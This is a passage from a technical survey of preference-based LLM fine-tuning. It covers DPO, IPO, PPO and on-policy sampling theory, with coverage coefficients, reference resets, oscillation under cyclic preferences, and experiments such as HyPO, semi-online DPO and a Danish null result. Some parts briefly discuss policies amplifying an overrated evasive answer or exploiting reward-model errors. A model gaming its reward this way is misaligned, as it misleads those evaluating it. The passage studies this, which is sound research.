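The factor e^(2R_max) in XPO's guarantee, like the similar factor in χPO's bound, comes from one-sided comparisons, which one response almost always wins. Suppose the reference policy produces a response with reward 0, and the learner must determine whether a new response has a reward of 5 or 6. The new response would beat the reference response 99.3% of the time if its reward is 5 and 99.8% of the time if it is 6. Telling these rates apart takes about 45 times as many comparisons as detecting a one-point gap between two responses compared directly, where the better response wins 73% of the time. For rewards of 10 and 11,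 it takes about 6,600 times as many.

Always using the reference as the opponent guarantees that the two responses differ, but as the model improves, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels carry little information. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by limiting rewards to between 0 and 1, so no response beats another more than 73% of the time. Many real pairs are more one-sided. If the true rewards range up to 5, the e^(2/β) in the greedy bound also becomes e^(10/β).

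*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, the first algorithm without an exponential dependence on R_max. The paper argues that this dependence was a real weakness of the earlier algorithms and not only of their proofs. Xie and colleagues had regarded it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, since all earlier guarantees had it.

According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which continues this work with a data-dependent exploration bonus, these methods optimise preference regret, which is the shortfall in win probability rather than reward. Confusing a 99.3% win rate with 99.8% adds at most half a percentage point of regret, however large the rewards are. Improving the labels in this way does not help the model produce a rare response for the first time, so the sampling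 bound of Foster and colleagues still applies.

### Choosing pairs to speed up training

Even if the data covers every response, the choice of pairs affects how many training steps DPO takes. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi et al., 2024) studies this in a setting where each response has its own score and the gradients are exact, as if every pair had unlimited labels.

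DPO corrects an error in a pair's implicit reward gap at a speed proportional to the slope of the logistic curve at that gap. As the gap goes from 0 to 1, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.197. If the sampler chooses responses uniformly, a step size that fully corrects the pairs with the steepest slope leaves up to 21% of the error on the others after the first step. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step.

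A sampler can compensate by choosing each pair with probability inversely proportional to the slope. For a reward gap of z, the inverse slope is 2 + e^z + e^(−z), so the sampler can mix uniform pairs with pairs in which one response is sampled to favour high rewards and the other to favour low rewards. The same step size then corrects every pair almost fully. Each step leaves an error of roughly the square of the previous one, so an error of 0.1 falls to about 0.01 and then 0.0001. The paper proves this quadratic rate for its proposed samplers. Since the true rewards are unknown in practice, an online version has to rely on the current implicit rewards.

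These rates assume that the sampler can reach every response, which is feasible for a short list but not for text. Uniform sampling over all 100-token strings would produce almost only gibberish, and a sampler built from the current policy misses the responses that the policy misses. The speed-up is therefore useful once the model has started to produce good responses. Kim and colleagues address the related problem of noisy labels with a sampler that chooses pairs based on how much information they give about the features.

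## How coverage changes when the model generates its own comparison data

In on-policy DPO, the model being trained also generates the responses to be compared, so each update changes how well the next batch covers the best policy. Kim and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, each update improves the next batch's coverage. Other ways of training on the model's own responses can reduce coverage, making the best response rarer even as the average reward rises.

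### How one batch improves the next

In the on-policy DPO that Kim and colleagues study, each round minimises the DPO loss on the new batch alone, while the original reference policy stays in the loss throughout. The policies have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)),

where φ(x, y) is a list of features and θ a list of weights. Setting θ to zero gives the reference policy, and some θ\* gives the best policy π\*. If θ\* has length at most R, training starts within a distance R of its target.

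Let C(r) be the largest feature-coverage coefficient for π\* when the responses come from a policy within distance r of θ\*. C(0) is 1, because π\* covers itself perfectly, and C(r) is never larger than e^(2r). If the policy in round k is within r_k of the target and the batch contains n comparisons, then with high probability the next policy is within r_(k+1), where

r_(k+1)² ≈ A · C(r_k) / n.

Apart from a logarithm, A is the same in every round. It is proportional to 1/β² and depends on the number of features. A smaller radius gives a smaller coefficient, which makes the next radius smaller.

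Take R = 5, β = 1/5 and C(5) = 10,000, and ignore every constant in A except 1/β², so that A is 25. Suppose also that C(r) = 10,000^(r/5), which respects the e^(2r) limit. With 40,000 comparisons per round, the error shrinks as follows:

| Round | Radius before | Coverage coefficient | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

If all 120,000 comparisons had come from the reference policy, the same formula would give a radius of 1.4. Smaller batches can also shrink the radius, but only above a threshold size. Batches of 11,000 bring it below 0.1 in five rounds, while batches of 10,000 leave it at 5 no matter how many rounds are run.

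Halving the radius takes 40,000 comparisons when it is 5, about 630 when it is 1, and 3,600 when it is 0.2. The early batches have to be large because coverage is poor, and the late ones have to be large because the remaining error is small and hard to measure. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data at the start and end of training than in the middle.

### The saving over a fixed dataset

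Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for offline learning. If all the compared responses come from the reference policy, then in the worst case any method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of θ\*, where C stands for C(R). Their construction has one prompt and a target that is nearly uniform over d responses, some of which the reference almost never produces. Up to logarithmic factors, on-policy DPO needs a total of

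R²/ε² or C·log(R/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger.

With C = 10,000 and R = 5, and ignoring constants, the totals are:

| Target error ε | Offline, at least | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

At ε = 0.1, the two on-policy terms are 2,500 and 39,000, so the second makes up most of the total. On-policy training has no advantage when a rough answer is enough, but its advantage grows as the required accuracy increases, until it levels off at C/R², which is 400 here.

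Offline learning and on-policy sampling both need the amount of data set by C at least once, because the first on-policy batch comes from the reference policy. After that, on-policy sampling needs less data, because an offline learner needs that amount again for every further gain in precision.

The accuracy in the middle row is already high enough to bring the policy close to the best value of the training objective. An error of 0.1 limits KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) to at most 0.01 nats, so with β = 0.2 the policy's objective value is at most 0.002 below that of the best policy.

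### What the result assumes

The proof requires preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model for the true reward. If another language model does the labelling, training converges to that model's preferences. The target's responses must also vary in every feature direction. Finally, β must be roughly 1/R or smaller, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards, because the factor e^(4βR) inside A otherwise becomes large.

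The minimum batch size is the most demanding condition. With ten features and the values of C and R used above, the constants in the proof require about 360 billion comparisons per batch for 95% confidence, even if the target's responses vary as evenly as possible across the features. These constants are probably loose, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the data requirement scales than for planning a training run. C(R) is also the largest coefficient of any policy within distance R of the target, so it can be much larger than the reference policy's own coefficient.

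Kim and colleagues extend the argument to reward distillation, in which a reward model scores both responses and training fits the implicit reward gap to the difference in scores. Because a numerical gap carries more information than a single win or loss, the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, though it can't fall below the reward model's own error.

### A sampler that needs two rounds

The dependence on C arises because the first responses come from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues remove this dependence by mixing in pairs from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. They build it with G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty over all possible predictions. With a single feature, the design puts half its weight on the response with the lowest value of that feature and half on the response with the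 highest, even if the reference policy almost never generates either.

1. In the first round, half of the pairs come from the reference policy and half from the design. The design pairs limit the reward error on every possible response, so the policy that DPO fits to this batch already covers π\* well.
2. In the second round, half of the pairs come from this new policy and half from the design. The new policy's own pairs now determine the rewards accurately on the responses that π\* produces.

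Each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons for d features, regardless of C. With d = 10 and the earlier values of R and ε, that is 25,000.

This doesn't contradict the sampling lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which assumes that a learner discovers a response's features only by sampling it. The design instead requires the features of every response to every prompt in advance. For a language model, finding the responses with extreme feature values would mean searching all possible text. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate design problem for every prompt.

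### How the best response can become rarer

Training on rewards can reduce coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to get a best response, which is 1/π(best) for a single prompt. As mentioned in the second section, they prove that this number can become exponentially large under REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm. One of their simulations illustrates the cause.

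The simulation has one prompt and 102 responses. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. A second response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3, and 100 worthless responses share the rest. Each response has its own softmax score. Before the KL penalty comes into play, the gradient changes the score of response y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

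The average reward starts at 0.33, so the first update raises the best response's score by 0.042 and the second response's by 0.157. The second response gains faster because it is more common. After normalisation, the best response loses probability even though its reward is the highest. The average reward still rises because the second response displaces worthless ones. Once the second response dominates, the average is close to 0.8, and the best response's score grows by only about 0.2 times its tiny probability at each step, so the average reward plateaus for a long time. With exact gradients and β at 0.042, the policy took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

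The theorem uses a similar problem in which the best response starts at a probability of 1/6, so the initial coefficient is 6. The second-best reward is 1 − 3ε, and training has to get within ε of the maximum and stay there, which requires β to be at most about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.0001, the best response's probability at some point falls below 1 in 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps at the largest step size the theorem allows. At ε = 0.001, the corresponding bounds are only 1 in 390 for the probability and 680 steps for training. At ε = 0.01, the bound is uninformative.

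In this construction, a policy stuck on the second-best response loses 3ε in reward, so the extreme delays occur when the loss is tiny. In the simulation, a plateau also occurs with a loss of 0.2, but the delay is thousands of steps rather than billions.

The KL penalty helps. Without it, the lower bound at ε = 0.001 is about 4 × 10^25 steps. But a penalty weak enough to allow nearly maximal reward raises the probability of the best response only after that response has become very rare.

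### Resetting the reference policy

A strong penalty would keep the best response from becoming rare. In the simulation, however, the best policy under a fixed reference with β at 1.28 has an average reward of only 0.47. Huang and colleagues solve this problem by moving the reference:

1. Set the reference to the current policy π_t.
2. Train the next policy to maximise the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_t).
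3. Repeat.

If each stage finds the exact maximum, the policy after t stages is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(t·r(y)/β).

At every stage, the probability of the best response increases or stays the same. The gap to the maximum reward is at most β log(C_ref)/t, where C_ref is the starting coefficient.

With β at 1.28 and the reference reset every 100 gradient steps, the simulated policy reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps. With resets every 10 steps, it took 520 steps. According to the formula, 30 exact stages with β at 1.28 give the same policy as a fixed reference with β at 1.28/30 = 0.043. That is almost exactly the penalty in the slow run, so by that point the slow run and the run with resets every 100 steps were heading for nearly the same policy. The resets let training approach it without losing the best response on the way.

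The guarantee still holds if each stage has errors, provided they are very small. After T stages the gap is at most β log(2C_ref)/T, and for most prompts the policy at every stage produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model. With C_ref = 6, β = 1 and a final gap of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 stages, each within about 6 × 10^(−9) nats of its target. Huang and colleagues prove that PPO-like algorithms can reach such accuracy when policies and rewards are linear in known features, using a number of gradient steps proportional to C_ref/ε³. They note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per stage.

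### Whether the reference should move

Kim and colleagues advise against these resets. REBEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, fits log probability ratios to reward differences and uses the current policy as the reference in each round. Kim and colleagues call this iteration flawed because repeated rounds drive the policy towards a single response. Huang and colleagues prove that an on-policy version of REBEL reaches nearly maximal reward efficiently. Both conclusions follow from the formula for π_t in the previous subsection.

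The two papers judge resets differently because they have different goals. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, one has a reward one point higher, and β is 1. The KL-regularised target gives the better response 73% of the time, which is also how often annotators prefer it. After five resets, the policy gives it 99.3% of the time. This is progress for Huang and colleagues, who want the highest expected reward, but an overshoot for Kim and colleagues, who want the policy to match the fixed target. Kim and colleagues' language-model runs with REBEL also got worse after the third round.

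A developer who wants the fixed target can still reset the reference. The formula implies that T exact stages, each with a penalty of Tβ, reach the same solution as a fixed reference with a penalty of β, so the developer only needs to stop after T stages. Kim and colleagues propose another correction that keeps the moving reference but subtracts β log(π_t/π_ref) from the reward, so the target stays the same regardless of the number of rounds.

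If the reward is an estimate, maximising it also magnifies its errors. In the first section's example of an overrated evasive answer, exact training at β = 1 did little harm. Five rounds of resets at the same β have the same effect as one round at β = 0.2, which raised the evasive answer's share from 1% to 60%. New preference labels could prevent this, because after three rounds the evasive answer makes up 17% of responses and annotators would see it often. This problem does not arise in the theory of Huang and colleagues, which assumes that the learner observes true rewards.

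The papers also seem to disagree about on-policy DPO with a fixed reference. Huang and colleagues write that it is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same optimum as the objective in their theorem. That reason alone is not enough, because two methods can reach the same optimum by different paths. A short calculation supports the claim in one case. If DPO uses a squared loss on observed rewards, each response has its own score, and training takes one gradient step per batch, then that step is 4β times the REINFORCE step.

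Kim and colleagues instead minimise the loss fully on each batch. In the simulated problem, with exact averages and the squared loss, this would reach the optimum in one round, because every response has nonzero probability and the fit fully corrects each response's implicit reward. With finite batches, the rare response has to appear in the data. Their theorem ensures this through its condition on C(R). When β is as small as in the simulation, C(R) can be exponentially large, even though the starting policy's own coefficient there is at most 16.

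### Sampling when preferences don't fit one reward scale

So far the best policy has been fixed, and sampling has only affected how quickly training finds it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and gives the learner unlimited data that includes every response. The sampling distribution still matters in this setting because it changes which policy training aims for.

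IPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is response y's average win rate against responses drawn from the sampling distribution μ. Suppose response A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time.

| Response | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average, uniform sampling | Average, C sampled 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
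| A | 50% | 51% | 51% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| B | 49% | 50% | 99% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| C | 49% | 1% | 50% | 33.3% | 25.3% |

A beats every other response, but with uniform sampling and a uniform reference, IPO makes B the most probable because B beats C so often. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the samples. With unlimited data from the uniform sampler, DPO also favors B, giving it an implicit reward 0.69 higher than A's.

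Broader sampling makes the ranking worse in this example, so good coverage in the statistical sense doesn't guarantee a good target. The paper proves that every fixed sampling distribution fails in this way for some set of preferences. For any preferences with an overall winner, some sampling distribution ranks the winner first, but choosing that distribution requires knowing the preferences. The paper also proves that DPO's solution is independent of μ only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

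IPO ranks responses correctly under every sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. All Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this. Sampling still affects how concentrated the policy is. For example, if two good responses have rewards of 2 and 1 and a bad one has a reward of −4, both good responses beat the bad one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it barely separate them. When the bad response makes up 98% of the samples, IPO with β at 0.1 gives the best response only 1.09 times the probability of the second. When it makes up 10%, the ratio is 8.0. On-policy sampling causes the same shift because the model generates fewer bad responses as it improves.

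### Oscillation, collapse and stability

The paper then repeats IPO over many rounds. A fraction λ of the compared responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution. The reference policy for round t is proportional to π_t^ρ · π_ref^(1−ρ), so ρ = 0 keeps the original reference and ρ = 1 resets it fully. If the process settles, its final policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( w(y) / (β(1 − ρ)) ),

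where w(y) is the average win rate against the final mix of samples. Partial resets therefore act like a smaller β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the original reference and one wins 73% of comparisons. With β at 0.5, IPO gives it a share of 61% if ρ is 0 and 99% if ρ is 0.9.

With full resets, the policy collapses. If preferences are strongly transitive, with a strict advantage at each step of the ranking, the paper proves that the top response's probability approaches 100%. This damages coverage. When one response has a probability of 99%, only about 2% of on-policy pairs contain two different responses, so new labels provide almost no information about the alternatives.

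For partial resets, the paper proves a lower bound on the top response's eventual share and concludes that more on-policy sampling increases concentration. The bound doesn't establish this, because it contains the factor λ(1 − λ) and gives no information when all sampling is on-policy. The earlier example shows the effect of λ more clearly, since removing bad responses from the samples widened the gap between the good ones.

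If preferences form a cycle, on-policy training may never settle. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays rock collects data in which paper wins, so the next policy favours paper, and the one after that favours scissors. Let each response beat its victim with probability ½ + m, and let the original reference and the fixed sampling distribution both be uniform. The policy then oscillates around the uniform mixture if

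ρ² + m²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

A separate theorem guarantees that the process settles, for any preferences, if

ρ + λM/(2β) < 1,

where M is the spectral norm of the matrix of win rates minus ½. It equals √3·m for the cycle. If each response wins 80% of the time against its victim and all sampling is on-policy, the two conditions give:

| Reference policy | Oscillates if β is below | Certain to settle if β is above |
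|---|---|---|
| Fixed (ρ = 0) | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Mostly reset (ρ = 0.9) | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Fully reset (ρ = 1) | any β | no β |

Replacing half of the on-policy responses with ones from the fixed distribution halves every threshold in the first two rows. DPO oscillates under a similar condition, with a threshold of 0.69 instead of 0.17 for a fixed reference.

These proofs assume preferences are known exactly, so the oscillation and collapse don't come from noisy labels or missing data. Kim and colleagues' theorem rules out oscillation by assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, which can't form cycles, and rules out drift towards a single response by keeping the reference fixed.

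The paper tested the predictions by simulating the process on preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored responses on several attributes. For each pair of responses to a prompt, it chose one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of four responses and 118 cyclic ones. Over 3,000 rounds, raising either ρ or λ/β increased the average oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentrated the policy in the transitive ones. The cycles come partly from switching attributes between pairs, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often a single annotator's preferences are cyclic. The simulations also updated four probabilities with the exact formula, whereas a language model would have to learn each update from a finite batch.

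## Experiments comparing offline, online and mixed training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of on-policy DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on newly sampled responses and had a language model pick the better response in each pair. Tang and colleagues also favoured on-policy sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Fresh responses helped in most later experiments too, but it is harder to establish why, because runs that sample fresh responses usually also use more labels, and sometimes a different labeller.

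### Several rounds of on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with public models. The task was TL;DR summarisation, with a small Pythia model as the policy and a larger Pythia reward model as the annotator. In each of the online run's five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries of every post, the reward model chose between them, and DPO trained the policy on the new pairs. The offline run made five passes through the pairs from the first round.

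Both runs therefore began with the same responses and labels and trained for the same number of steps. Averaged over five repetitions, on-policy DPO gained much more in reward and in win rate as judged by GPT-5 mini. Offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. Kim and colleagues say this confirms an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues.

A second comparison, on general chat, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used prompts from UltraFeedback and labels from the reward model ArmoRM. Kim and colleagues ran DPO, preference distillation and the method from *REBEL* (2024), described in the previous section. Preference distillation uses the reward model's probability that one response is better instead of a hard choice. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The starting model scored 32.0.

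| Method | Offline | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 (3 epochs) | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 (3 epochs) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 |
| REBEL | 33.9 (5 epochs) | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

For DPO, one on-policy round did worse than three offline epochs. On-policy training moved ahead in the second round and led by 4.2 points by the third, or 2.4 points without the length correction. However, offline DPO did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scoring 57.2 against 55.5 for on-policy DPO.

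If the offline chat run reused one batch of pairs, as the summarisation run did, the on-policy run had three times as many labelled pairs. Kim and colleagues' theorem compares the two approaches at the same total number of comparisons, so these experiments don't test it. Isolating the effect of fresh responses would require an offline run with three labelled pairs of responses for each prompt, all written by the starting model.

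REBEL's AlpacaEval score fell slightly after the third round, from 43.8 to 42.9 by round five, while a version corrected for the moving reference rose from 42.7 to 44.1. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a one-point change could be sampling error.

### DPO against PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO with two methods that use fresh responses, PPO and iterative DPO. In the paper's version of iterative DPO, the latest model writes new responses and a learned reward model labels them. After each round, the latest model becomes the reference policy.

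One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and SafeRLHF, a dataset with human labels for helpfulness and safety. Evaluation models not used in training scored the results.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO, after supervised training on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
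| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The supervised model was trained on Alpaca, a different dataset, and Xu and colleagues suspected that this mismatch caused DPO's poor result. When they trained the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before running DPO, DPO's safety rate rose by 16 points without any online sampling. A coverage explanation predicts such an improvement, though supervised training on safe responses also teaches safety directly.

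Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but stayed far behind on helpfulness. Both methods scored fresh responses with a learned reward model, so fresh responses alone were not enough to match PPO. The gap was smaller on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues with human preferences. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 36% of comparisons, iterative DPO's better in 28%, and the rest as ties.

Xu and colleagues also trained on programming problems, where test cases give nearly perfect labels. On the introductory problems in APPS, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% within five attempts after supervised training. PPO raised this to 44.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. On the harder CodeContests problems, the supervised model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. The offline pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's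 own attempts, and the model trained on them wrote meaningless fragments of code.

PPO outperformed iterative DPO only after careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no other adjustments, it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, well below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages (how much better each response scored than expected) raised this to 38.1%. The rest of the gain came from using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one.

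### Where the best responses lie

If fresh samples help by improving coverage, they should matter most when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They defined the quality of a response by its length alone, trained a reward model on preference pairs, and ran PPO against it.

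| Scenario | Best responses | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, which is rare under the reference | Faster progress and higher true reward |
| Mode Length | Close to the average length, which is common under the reference | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible, with mostly short responses in the preference data | Faster progress, with larger gaps than in Min Length |

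Each PPO update used 64 responses, and runs collected between 64 and 256 responses at a time. Samples were stalest in the run that collected 256, which refreshed them every four updates. Even this short delay slowed training when the best responses were rare. The pattern was similar in a simpler problem with ten-token responses and an exactly known reward, where stale samples did much less harm when the best responses were already common.

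These results fit the coverage account well, but length is an unusually easy quality to learn. A dataset with varied lengths covers the one feature that matters, so the reward model can extrapolate to responses shorter than most it has seen. When quality depends on many features, fresh samples may lead the policy to responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. Tajwar and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference benchmark. Fresher samples again gave higher reward, but they did not vary where the best responses lay in that experiment.

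Some reuse of samples did little harm. In the Min Length scenario, PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, because it excludes responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. A supervised method that imitated the best of several sampled responses improved when it used each batch twice, but excessive reuse limited its performance.

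The choice of loss mattered in the same scenarios as data freshness. Offline DPO and supervised training on the preferred responses performed similarly in Mode Length. In Min Length and Skew Length, where good responses were rare, offline DPO beat supervised training, and on-policy DPO did best. Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects by distinguishing mode-seeking losses from mode-covering ones.

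Suppose the best policy π\* gives each of two good responses 49.95% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. The two directions of the KL divergence rank imperfect policies differently:

| Policy π | KL(π ‖ π\*) | KL(π\* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same good response | 0.69 | infinite |
| Gives all three responses equally often | 1.67 | 0.40 |

A mode-seeking method minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), so it can concentrate probability on one good response and remove it from bad ones. Reinforcement learning on the KL-penalised objective minimises this divergence, as the first section showed. Supervised training on a fixed set of weighted responses minimises a divergence in the other direction. This makes it mode-covering, so it tends to keep probability on every good response and is slow to remove it from bad ones.

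For DPO, the argument relies on a weaker lemma, which proves that for any model, there are some pairs on which lowering the losing response's probability widens the gap between winner and loser faster than only raising the winner's. A given dataset may not consist of such pairs. More importantly, offline and on-policy DPO both lower the probability of losing responses, so this effect can't explain why on-policy DPO does better. Tajwar and colleagues describe the two benefits as complementary, with sampling providing coverage and the loss providing a stronger signal from each batch.

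### Fresh responses without new labels

HyPO's fresh responses have no labels, so it isolates one use of online data. Song and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with Pythia models. Each run made one pass through the preference data, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
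| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Additional labels therefore can't explain HyPO's lead. The win-rate gap is about two standard errors at the smaller size and more than five at the larger one. The lower KL is less informative by itself, since a larger β or fewer training steps could also have reduced it. In a longer run of five passes through the data, HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO.

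The theory behind HyPO explains the direction of this result better than its size. In the second section's example, a KL ball of radius 2 nats had a coverage coefficient above 100 million. At 27 nats, a bound based on KL-ball coverage is too loose to be useful for predicting performance.

To test general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO scored 30.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4 for DPO and 26.0 for the starting model. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

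The published PPO results that HyPO fell short of on summarisation come from *REBEL*, which used a similar set-up:

| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% |

At 1.4 billion parameters, the two papers report similar DPO results, so their other results can be compared. HyPO scores about five points below PPO and roughly the same as iterative DPO. At 2.8 billion, the papers' DPO results differ by nine points, so the gap between HyPO and PPO is uncertain.

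The *REBEL* results also suggest that limiting KL divergence from the reference model explains only part of PPO's advantage over DPO. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two methods had nearly the same KL divergence (29.6 nats for DPO and 29.3 for PPO), yet PPO's win rate was nine points higher. At 2.8 billion, PPO had a much lower KL divergence and a much higher win rate.

### How often to refresh the samples

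Fully online training has to pause at every step while the model generates new responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested a compromise called semi-online DPO, in which a copy of the model generates the responses and receives the latest weights only every s steps. Setting s to 1 gives online training, and never updating the copy gives offline training.

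The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The experiments also included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval responses, with a correction for length, and the later GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses.

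| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | too unstable | too unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

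In mathematics, offline DPO achieved a little over half of the online gain, and waiting 100 steps between refreshes did not detectably reduce performance. Lanchantin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for chat, but their Arena-Hard scores don't fully support it, because refreshing every 10 steps scored seven points below refreshing every step, with 95% intervals of about two points either way. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps, so 100 steps covered the data about three times.

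DPO succeeded in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments iterative DPO did worse than no preference training, despite nearly perfect labels. When the model failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues inserted a solution from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts, so both responses in every pair came from a recent version of the model. Their DPO runs also often diverged until they changed an optimiser setting. Either of these differences, or the change of task, could explain the better result, but the mathematics experiments do show that DPO can learn from automatically checked answers.

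This experiment comes closer to testing freshness alone than Kim and colleagues' does. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the offline run as the same pipeline with a generator that never changes. If it sampled new responses at each step, as that description implies, the offline and online runs had similar numbers of labelled pairs. However, some runs moved the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generator. As the previous section showed, moving the reference acts like a smaller β, so part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty. Keeping the reference fixed would avoid this problem, but in mathematics it increased the risk that responses would become extremely short.

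Online and semi-online training on mathematics also made the model's responses less varied, as the entropy of its next-token predictions fell sharply. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues could not measure this entropy change for offline DPO, because the samples in that run came from the unchanged starting model.

The benefits did not extend to kinds of prompts absent from training. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts gave 57.3% on Math500, and raised the Arena-Hard score to 57.1 from the 50.4 reached with chat alone. On-policy sampling improves coverage of responses to the training prompts, but the developer still has to choose prompts that cover the intended tasks.

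### A null result in Danish

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found no benefit from online training. In their main method, a model writes 64 responses to each prompt before training begins, and an external reward model scores them. DPO then uses pairs made up of the highest-scoring response and one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. They compared this with online DPO on seven Danish benchmark tasks, using the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

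To save compute, the online run generated only 16 responses per prompt. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the two responses in an online pair probably differed less in score. The benchmarks also tested abilities such as reading comprehension and factual knowledge, whereas the chat experiments above measured the quality of open-ended answers. Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive.

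They attribute it to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the errors of an external reward model. That can't be a general rule, because Kim and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues also used external reward models and found that online training did better. The explanation may still apply here, since the reward model was trained only on English preferences but scored Danish text.

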